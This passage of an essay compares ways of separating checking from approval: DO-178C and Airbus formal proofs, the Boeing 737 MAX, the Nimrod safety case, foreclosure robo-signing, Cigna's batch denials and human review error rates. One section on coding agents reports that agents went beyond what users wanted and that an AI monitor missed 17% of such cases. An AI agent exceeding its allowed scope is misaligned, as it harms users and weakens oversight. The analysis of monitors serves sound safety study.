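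So the institute has good reasons not to pay yet, but the two-year period does little to address them. It would run whether or not anyone came to understand the proof. The requirement to publish is more useful, because a journal would normally expect a written argument that its referees can follow, and nobody has finished writing one. "General acceptance" could mean that mathematicians agree the theorem is true, which nearly all of them already seem to do, or that they understand the proof, which Bridson has said he expects to take time. If the institute intends to wait until they understand it, it should say so in the rules, since someone could now reasonably argue that the community accepted the result in November.

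## Aviation and nuclear rules that separate checking from approval

The aviation industry, unlike the Clay Institute, has had written rules since 2011 on how much a formal proof counts. They set out which tests a proof about software can replace and what people must still examine by hand. They leave the decision to certify the aircraft to a government authority.

The main document is DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the industry body RTCA published in December 2011. Holloway notes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for software on commercial airplanes for about two decades.

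The company seeking certification, called the applicant, plans the work, writes the software, verifies it and keeps the records. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, says in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* that the applicant should meet every DO-178C objective for the software's level and produce records that show this. The authority audits the project while the work is under way and judges the evidence. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes certification in general as scrutiny of an argument that evidence justifies the safety claims about a system.

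An applicant that misses a DO-178C objective has to fix the problem or persuade the authority to accept an alternative, so a failed check comes close to blocking approval. Even after meeting every objective, the applicant still needs the authority's decision.

The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives these figures:

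| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

### What counts as independent

Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than the item's developer does it. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another tool vendor, says the purpose is to keep one misreading from affecting both the design and its check. For example, whoever writes a piece of source code can't also write the tests for its low-level requirements, which state what each small part of the program must do. The same person may write tests for the high-level requirements, because more people usually help to develop those.

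The checker doesn't have to work for another company or report to a different manager, and a suitable tool can take the person's place. This partial independence protects quite well against a shared misunderstanding but much less against the influence of a shared manager. Quality assurance staff, who check that a team has followed its own process, have more protection because they must have the authority to make sure someone corrects the problems they find.

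There is less evidence that these rules work than one might expect. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards are the reason. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report no deaths attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. This finding does not cover deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement.

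### An Airbus proof that replaced tests

Airbus was using formal proofs on aircraft software before the standard provided for them. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (1999), Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues described an experiment with Caveat, a tool for verifying C programs, and concluded that it could significantly reduce testing work. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus used Caveat in 2002 to prove that software for the A380 airliner met its low-level requirements.

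The proofs replaced unit tests, in which engineers run one small part of a program on selected inputs and compare the results with what they expect. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris say in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that the change affected only the design and unit-validation phases of the development process.

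Moy and Ledinot describe the method, which Airbus calls unit proof:

1. During design, an engineer writes a formal contract for each C function, stating what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function.
3. The tool works out how data moves through the code, and an engineer compares the result with the design.
4. The tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract, and an engineer analyses the outcome.

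Airbus then needed certification credit, meaning that the authority accepts a piece of evidence in place of an activity it would otherwise expect. DO-178B relied on testing, so Airbus presented unit proof as an alternative method of compliance and worked with the authorities to get it authorised. According to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), persuading them was apparently "not a trivial matter". Airbus later also used unit proof on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner.

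DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, has since turned this special arrangement into an ordinary option. A formal proof can be the primary evidence for many objectives, but the applicant has to make up for something that tests provide. When engineers run tests, they also measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised, and this can expose poor tests, missing requirements or code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes four other activities. Airbus divided the work as follows:

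| Activity in DO-333 | What the tool contributed | Work outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the evidence covers every requirement | Proved each formal property for all permitted inputs | Verifying every assumption behind the proofs |
| Show that the requirements are complete | Checked that each contract specifies a behaviour for every possible input | Reading the contracts to see whether they fix the value of every output |
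| Find unintended flows of data | Extracted the flows from the code | Comparing them with the design |
| Find code that no requirement calls for | Proved the properties of all code that can run | An independent manual review for code that can never run |

Reviewers read the contracts manually to catch the kind of gap that let a sorting program return an empty list. Suppose a function should limit a rudder command to 20 degrees in either direction, but its contract requires only that the output be between −20 and 20. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this contract, and the tool would prove that it does, but the rudder would never move. A reviewer who checks whether the contract determines the output's value would notice that it allows any value in the range. The repaired contract requires the output to equal the command when the command is within the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise.

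The proof covers the C source, but the aircraft runs compiled code, so Airbus engineers also analysed the compiler's output. The high-level requirements were written in ordinary prose, so Airbus still tested whether the parts worked together. Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof nevertheless took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because it made maintenance easier. They also say that no formal method can detect every missing requirement, and that faults in systems already in use tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

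### When a tool needs its own check

Accepting a proof from Caveat means trusting the tool that produced it. Rapita Systems' *SOI #3* explains that if a team uses a tool to meet a DO-178C objective and doesn't verify the tool's output, it must qualify the tool under DO-330. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works as intended. Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012) reports that the earlier guidance on tools was needlessly hard to apply and lacked detail. The committee made DO-330 a separate document partly so that other industries, such as space and medical devices, could use it.

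The condition about unverified output saves applicants a lot of work. For example, they rarely qualify a compiler, because examining the compiled code takes less effort. By the same logic, Lean's tactics would not need qualification, because the kernel checks whatever they produce, but the kernel itself would, unless the team used another tool to check its results.

### The nuclear rule on design checks

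The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces quality assurance rules for nuclear plants. Criterion III of these rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, requires measures for checking that a design is adequate, such as a design review, a second calculation by an alternate or simplified method, or a suitable programme of tests. The checkers must be people other than the original designers, but they "may be from the same organization".

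A designer's supervisor is the most convenient second person to ask, and often has the power to release the design too. But a supervisor who glances at a drawing and signs it has not checked its adequacy in any of those three ways. To check the load on a pipe support, for instance, someone could recalculate it by a simpler method and compare the answers. A glance can't reveal a wrong load, so signing after one is a rubber stamp even if the supervisor had no part in the design. Many supervisors also chose the approach or supplied the starting figures, which makes them designers for this purpose. A supervisor who had no part in the design and does the calculation can serve as the checker.

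Criterion III separates the checker from the designer, but not necessarily from the approver. The same manager could still set the deadline, receive the checker's report and approve the design.

### Reasons for keeping the jobs apart

Checking and approving require different knowledge, and few people know all of it well. Reading Airbus's contracts takes an understanding of logic and C, while deciding whether an aircraft may carry passengers takes knowledge of how pilots behave, how airlines maintain their fleets and what else could fail at the same time.

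A checker whose signature releases a product knows the consequences of refusing to sign. If someone else decides whether to release it, the checker can report a fault without personally stopping a delivery. Some pressure remains, since a manager may resent the report just as much, but the checker has less reason to pass the product.

Separating checking from approval also lets a checker report incomplete results. A checker might report that 48 of 50 contracts are sound and that nobody can justify the sensor range assumed in the other two. An approver can use that, perhaps by ordering a flight test or restricting how pilots use the system. A checker who also had to approve or refuse the system would have to reduce the same finding to a yes or a no. The Kepler referees could report that they were nearly certain but not finished because it was the editors' job to decide what to do about it.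 The editors also remained answerable for publishing, since an approver who makes a separate decision can't easily blame the checker for it.

All this takes money and time. Moy and Ledinot say that verification under DO-178B can cost up to seven times more than other development activities, although independence accounts for only part of that. LDRA points out that a company that hires outside checkers also has to supervise them, because the applicant remains responsible for compliance. Machine-produced proofs can reduce the work of a second check. At the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, specialists needed about a person-month to set up an analysis proving that flight-control software could handle abnormal inputs. A group separate from the developers could then rerun it on new versions, saving roughly a person-month per release.

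A more serious objection is that the approver may simply repeat what the checker found. An official who lacks the time to read the evidence, or the knowledge to question it, adds only a signature. This can be worse than a single signature, because the checker may be less careful if they expect someone else to look, and the public sees two approvals when only one person has examined the evidence. Separation is worth the extra work when failures can kill people, but only if the approver is able to disagree with the checker.

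### Delegated approval on the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both accidents involved MCAS, a software function that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA certified the flight controls. The team had members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

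US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Boeing employed an authorised unit of about 1,500 people, who acted for the FAA when they found that a design complied with the rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, with about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The office also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

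The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more items as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS. For those items, a finding by Boeing's staff was in effect also the approval.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. But the team found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

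The MAX case supports the argument about pressure fairly directly. The team saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and the FAA had already made a formal finding on the subject after interviewing them. The employees also had little opportunity to pass on doubts. They had to try to settle problems inside Boeing's unit first, and they had to give the unit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA.

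View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favour of delegation, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing, and argues that the agency could never reproduce the company's knowledge. This is a good reason to have Boeing's engineers do most of the checking, but a much weaker reason to let them approve the result, because an approver can question an assumption without being able to design the aircraft. Delegation may also have made the FAA's shortage of knowledge worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggests that FAA engineers may have lacked the insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved.

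### Failures that separation would not have prevented

Some of the worst mistakes would probably have got past an independent approver who read the same documents and applied the same rules.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

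which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A crew that took ten seconds would have faced 2.7 degrees. The four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, and an airline pilot does not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. But an applicant had to justify its figure for recognition time only if it was below one second. An FAA engineer who followed the guidance would have had no reason to object.

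Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to its normal trim after each. It relied on pilots to deal with the hazard before it had considered removing the hazard from the design. The system had no safeguard such as comparing several sensors and ignoring one that disagreed.

The safety analysis was also out of date. It covered revision C of the requirements for the MCAS software, in which the function worked only at high speed. Boeing added low speeds in revision D after flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and did not update the analysis. The certification plans did not describe the low-speed function either, and descriptions of MCAS were scattered over several documents. The FAA did not receive information about the hazards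 until it was too late to influence the design. If the FAA had given the approval instead of Boeing, the file would still have lacked this information.

A machine-produced proof would not have helped much. The faults that the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes were in the requirements and the assumptions about pilots, so a proof that the code moved the stabiliser exactly as specified could have been correct without revealing them. The collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones had the same kind of weakness.

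Besides moving the approval, the team asks the FAA to demand evidence for an applicant's assumptions, including those about pilot reaction times, and to refuse descriptions of a function that are split among many documents. It also asks the FAA to encourage manufacturers to have a safety group that is independent of the designers and can influence the design. Such a group could act while the aircraft is still fairly easy to change, whereas an approver at the end can often only accept the design or delay it. The team's chairman, Christopher Hart, warned in his covering letter that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

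### Returning certificates to Boeing

In 2019 the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. A type certificate covers the design itself, which included MCAS. An FAA inspector could therefore have examined every MAX built before the crashes and found that each one matched Boeing's design.

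The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to issue certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to restore this authority in August 2023. It also reports that a government inspector general found they had used no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and Boeing resumed issuing all certificates on 20 July 2026.

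The alternating weeks were a sensible test and gave far better evidence than three inspections. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and may have been more careful because of it. Comparable findings also can't reveal a defect that both groups miss, just as agreement between Lean's kernel and Nanoda did not reveal the faults they shared. The FAA has not authorized Boeing's unit to approve the MAX 7 and MAX 10 designs on its own. A similar comparison for design approvals would take much longer, because certifying a major design typically takes about five years.

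## Reviews that became rubber stamps

Separating the checker from the approver, as aviation rules do, protects nobody if the checker signs without looking. The independent safety adviser for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft signed without looking before a fire in one of them killed 14 people in 2006. US mortgage companies around 2010 and the health insurer Cigna in 2022 also recorded checks that their staff had barely done.

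These people were checking an engineering analysis, loan records and the output of an algorithm, not proofs. But someone who signs off on a proof after a glance at Lean's double tick could fail for the same reasons.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for two years at the request of the Defence Secretary. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, entered a compartment in the lower fuselage and touched a hot-air pipe.

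The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out that, on this account, nothing had broken. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it worked as designed, and the crew and maintenance staff had done their jobs correctly. Inspecting the parts for faults would not have revealed the danger, which was in the design. The Nimrod's safety case was the best opportunity to notice it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UK regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002.

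The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how this safety case got its signatures:

1. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both groups.
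2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.
3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
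4. The customer, a Ministry of Defence group called the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, also signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the task.
5. The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself, classing H73 as "Tolerable". The safety case was complete by 2005.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

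QinetiQ approved the report without opening it, so its review was a rubber stamp in the strict sense. Even a reader who didn't understand fuel systems could have noticed that 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open". In its own assessment, the project team did consider hazard H73 but got it wrong.

The safety case also contained plainly false statements, which the Military Aviation Authority lists. The last column below shows where a checker might have found the truth.

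| Claim in the safety case | What was true | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | The drawings, or the aircraft |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Ask anyone who flew a Nimrod |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition | The pipe |
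| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 there was a leak every fortnight | Maintenance records |

The last claim fails a simple arithmetic check. A leak every fortnight is 26 a year. At one leak per million flying hours, 26 leaks would take 26 million hours, or almost 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night for a year. The gap narrows if the estimate was for each coupling, since an aircraft has many. But a reviewer who had only the safety case would have seen a reassuringly low estimate.

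### Why everyone signed

The Review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, the safety case becomes paperwork, done only to get a signature. This assumption was probably the main cause. It explains why QinetiQ could sign unread reports without anyone objecting, and why the project team so readily called the remaining risks tolerable.

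Poor access to the evidence made matters worse. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the full safety case was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, and the people who operated the aircraft at RAF Kinloss did not know it existed. But poor access doesn't excuse QinetiQ, whose job included checking the work. The length of the safety case may also have contributed. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general were long and repetitive, often padded to justify an invoice or to give the report a "thud factor".

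Refusing to sign would also have caused immediate trouble, while signing caused little. The defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former senior RAF officer who said that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budget, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness.

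In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that mistakes had been made in the hazard assessment. The danger was easy enough to describe once someone thought about it. Army Technology reports that Baber called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe.

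### A separate reviewer who still failed

The Nimrod arrangement was rather good on paper. One company did the analysis, a second advised on it, and the customer decided whether to accept it. The Ministry of Defence had already separated the check from the approval, so that separation could not have been the missing safeguard.

The Review found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and that the project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work. A defender of separation could therefore argue that QinetiQ was independent only in name. That is partly right, and a clear duty to audit might have made someone open the reports. But QinetiQ was a different company from BAE Systems and had not written the analysis, so it had much of what independence is supposed to provide and didn't use it.

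A blocking rule, such as no sign-off while any hazard remains open, would have exposed the unfinished work at the handover, since a clerk could have counted the open hazards. It would not have stopped the project team from later closing H73 by giving it the wrong classification. Because a rule about the state of a document is easy to satisfy by changing the document, someone also had to compare the document with the aircraft.

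Haddon-Cave recommended that the services or the regulator write an aircraft's safety case themselves instead of hiring a company, and that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft have a major role in it. He also wanted regulation and auditing to be thoroughly independent, and in his 2013 speech he said that he was a great believer in "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". These recommendations fit together reasonably well, since the writers need to know the aircraft closely and the auditors need to be willing to annoy them.

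The government accepted 80 of Charles Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to Military Aviation Authority (2014), and set up the authority as a new regulator in April 2010. It rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". He proposed the change because a team told to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence of safety, and the Nimrod's 30 years of flying supplied plenty of it.

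Audits can fail in the same way as the documents they examine. Haddon-Cave cites a transport safety consultant who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. A piece in the London Review of Books compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose food-safety plan included physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. The inspecting environmental health officers missed the errors, and an outbreak followed.

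### Foreclosure affidavits

In nearly half of US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. If the borrower doesn't contest the case, the court usually decides it from documents. The most important document is an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee of the mortgage company states how much the borrower owes, based on personal knowledge of the records.

Lawyers for borrowers questioned some of these employees under oath in 2009 and 2010. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage said he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Xee Moua of Wells Fargo signed as many as 500 a day. At Chase, Beth Cottrell was one of eight people who together signed about 18,000 a month.

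In a month of 21 eight-hour days, Stephan would have had about a minute for each document if he had done nothing else. Moua would have had slightly less. Cottrell and her colleagues would have had about four and a half minutes each, which might be enough to compare a few figures with a computer record but not to check a disputed loan history. The rates alone therefore don't show in every case whether a proper review was possible. The signers' testimony is more damaging. Stephan said that he did not read every paragraph or check whether the exhibits were attached. Moua said that she checked only her own name and title. Newspapers called the practice robo-signing.

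Mortgage companies argued that these were faults of procedure, because most of the borrowers had stopped paying. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the affidavits sound. In each case, the court needed to know whether the borrower owed the stated sum to the named lender, and the signer had sworn to know this.

The volume of affidavits contributed, but the main cause was that the company needed a signature on a form and treated getting it as the job. Unlike the Nimrod's crews, the signers usually had access to the evidence, because the loan records were on the company's own computers. They faced no consequences for passing a bad affidavit unless a borrower's lawyer asked how they had checked it, and few borrowers had a lawyer.

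Separating the check from the approval would not have helped, because an independent judge already made the decision. But in an uncontested case the judge saw only the affidavit, and could not tell from it whether it had been prepared carefully. The practice came to light because borrowers stood to lose their homes and their lawyers could question the signers. In Stephan's Maine case, the judge withdrew an earlier ruling in the lender's favour.

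In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a settlement of about $25 billion with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. The sum also covered many other abuses, and much of it was relief for borrowers, so it is a poor measure of the penalty for false affidavits. The settlement's new servicing standards required signers to review the records themselves, and companies to employ enough people and give them reasonable time. They also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste, and the settlement appointed an independent monitor. These terms addressed the workload and incentives that led people to sign without reading, which a longer oath would not have done.

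### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepts for it. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that an algorithm flagged mismatches and company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is about 100 hours of work in total. Two minutes per denial would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 people working full-time for the two months. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, according to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna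 doctors denied 300,000 claims*. At the average rate, that would have taken her 20 hours.

The system let doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file, though they may have had access to it. A doctor who sees only that a test is missing from a list can't tell whether the patient had an unusual reason for needing it. ProPublica's figures do not show how many denials were wrong, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved.

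Cigna replied, in a statement read out by a PBS interviewer, that automation let it pay claims quickly and left its medical directors more time for complex reviews. It also said that patients who used in-network providers should not have to pay extra because of a denial.

The first part of this is a fair argument for automation. An insurer doesn't need a doctor to apply a simple rule, and a computer will at least apply it consistently. But the argument also makes the doctor's signature unnecessary. If the decision comes from a rule, the company could tell the patient so and make it easy to appeal. The signature suggests that a doctor used medical judgement, and 1.2 seconds is too short for that.

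A wrong denial also left someone else with the bill, and Becker's reports that the process may have saved Cigna millions of dollars a year when members did not appeal. A later ProPublica report, reposted by PNHP, describes a monthly dashboard that let more than 70 Cigna doctors compare how many cases each had handled. Three former medical directors said the dashboard showed that the company valued speed. Cigna said it did not allow doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and expected thorough, independent reviews. These statements were about cases prepared by nurses, but the pressure to work fast would presumably apply to batches too.

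At Cigna, a single click served as both the check and the approval. Having a second doctor approve the claims would have achieved very little, because that doctor would have received the same batches and appeared on the same dashboard. It would have been more useful to have someone outside the claims department open a random sample of the files and count the mistakes.

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including one based on insurance plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge considered whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had broken the plans' terms.

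### Permission requests from coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it asks for approval before doing most things that could cause damage. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post that users approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

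The 93% approval rate does not prove that the reviews were rubber stamps. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve 99.5% of the requests. A reviewer who refused 70 requests at random would approve 93% and would probably let all five dangerous ones through. We would need to know how many dangerous requests each reviewer refused to tell them apart.

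Still, Anthropic's worry seems well founded, even though the incentives are better than at Cigna, since users who approve a bad command may lose their own files. If they click through anyway, the volume of requests can wear people down even when they would be harmed by a mistake. They may also be unable to judge a long command without stopping to investigate it, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

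In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, so that it can work within those limits without asking for permission. This cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. In March 2026, Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which another AI model examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. This model is sensibly independent of the agent because it receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanation, which could otherwise persuade it to approve.

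When Anthropic tested the model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In auto mode, an action that passes goes ahead with no person involved, so passing the check now counts as approval. This is an improvement for users who had been switching off all permission requests, but not obviously for those who had been reading them.

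The sandbox is a better remedy for fatigue than separating the check from the approval, because it removes questions whose answers hardly matter. A second person who received the same stream of requests would get just as tired. Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 suggest that experienced users replaced approving each step with watching the work and stepping in. They let the agent run without asking in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often.

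### Recording what the reviewer did

A signature shows that a person was present at some point. In the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector worker with a background in investigations, argues that organisations should have to explain what the reviewer could see, check and stop.

Hopkins gives the example of a Florida lawyer who told a court that he had found invented cases in an AI-generated draft and removed them. Somebody filed the uncorrected draft anyway. By the lawyer's account, his check had found the fault, but nothing tied that check to the document that went to court. Hopkins therefore wants each approval to apply to a specific version. For a Lean proof, the reviewer could record the file's hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them.

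In another of his cases, AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither produced nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted her. They could have read the false transcripts closely and still missed most of this, just as a reader of the Nimrod safety case could not have learned from it that the fire suppression system did not exist.

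A sign-off form could ask for details that reviewers have to find in the evidence. An aircraft reviewer might have to give the date of the last fuel leak and say who inspected the pipe. Someone checking a formal statement could list the definitions they compared with the standard ones, and describe a bad program or trivial theorem they tested to see whether it would satisfy the statement. Reviewers could still invent answers, but they would have to lie about something specific, and a second person could catch them by checking one answer. Such forms also take longer to complete, so an organisation that introduces them without reducing the number of reviews will probably still get signatures without careful checks.

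## How many errors a second human check catches

The Nimrod's safety adviser and the foreclosure signers found nothing because they didn't look. Reviewers who do read the work also miss many errors. Researchers have measured how many by planting errors and counting those the reviewers report. At the BMJ, a general medical journal, reviewers reported only about three in ten of the serious planted errors.

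### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two training groups or a control group. The reviewers assessed three papers, the first before any training. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to papers already accepted for publication. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

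On average they reported 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. The training made little difference. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, also concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

The reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not, even though someone who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. So these figures are probably not low just because reviewers stopped listing errors early. The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of deciding which patients got which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

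Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. The researchers altered an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers from a journal's database, 221 of whom returned reports. The reviewers commented on two weaknesses on average, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Neither blinding reviewers nor requiring them to sign had a significant effect on how many weaknesses they found.

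### What a catch rate does to the risk

Suppose Lean has accepted 1,000 proofs, and 20 of them have a serious defect that no kernel could detect, such as a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. A reviewer with a catch rate of 30%, like those at the BMJ, checks them all and never rejects a sound proof. The reviewer catches six of the defective proofs, which leaves 14 among the 994 that pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a proof is defective from 2% to 1.4%.

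A second reviewer, like a second Lean checker, helps only by catching what the first one missed. If the two reviewers miss defects independently, 20 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 9.8 defects remain on average. If the second misses exactly the same defects as the first, 14 remain.

| Human checks | Defects left, on average | Share of passed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% |
| One, catching 30% | 14 of 994 | 1.4% |
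| Two, each catching 30%, independent | 9.8 of 989.8 | 1.0% |
| Two, each catching 30%, with the same blind spots | 14 of 994 | 1.4% |
| One, catching 90% | 2 of 982 | 0.2% |

Seven independent reviewers who each catch 30% of errors are needed to do better than one who catches 90%, because six would still miss about 12% (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). So an organisation with money for more checking should probably spend it first on giving one good reviewer more time.

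Reviewers who never speak to each other can also tend to catch the same defects, because some defects are easier to see than others. Suppose ten of the 20 defects are easy, so that each reviewer catches 60% of them, and nobody ever catches the other ten. Each reviewer's overall catch rate is still 30%. The first reviewer leaves four easy defects and ten hard ones. The second catches 60% of the four, which leaves 11.6 defects instead of the 9.8 that would remain if all 20 were equally hard to catch. Adding more reviewers would never bring the number below ten.

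This assumes that reviewers raise no false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 5% of the sound proofs would reject 49 of them along with the six defective ones. About nine in ten rejections would then be mistakes, and an approver who noticed this could easily start ignoring every rejection.

### Second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In 2016 trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Another researcher, who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked, compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find the errors. The hospital's policy required an independent check, in which the nurses don't tell each other what they expect to find, and explained in detail how to do one.

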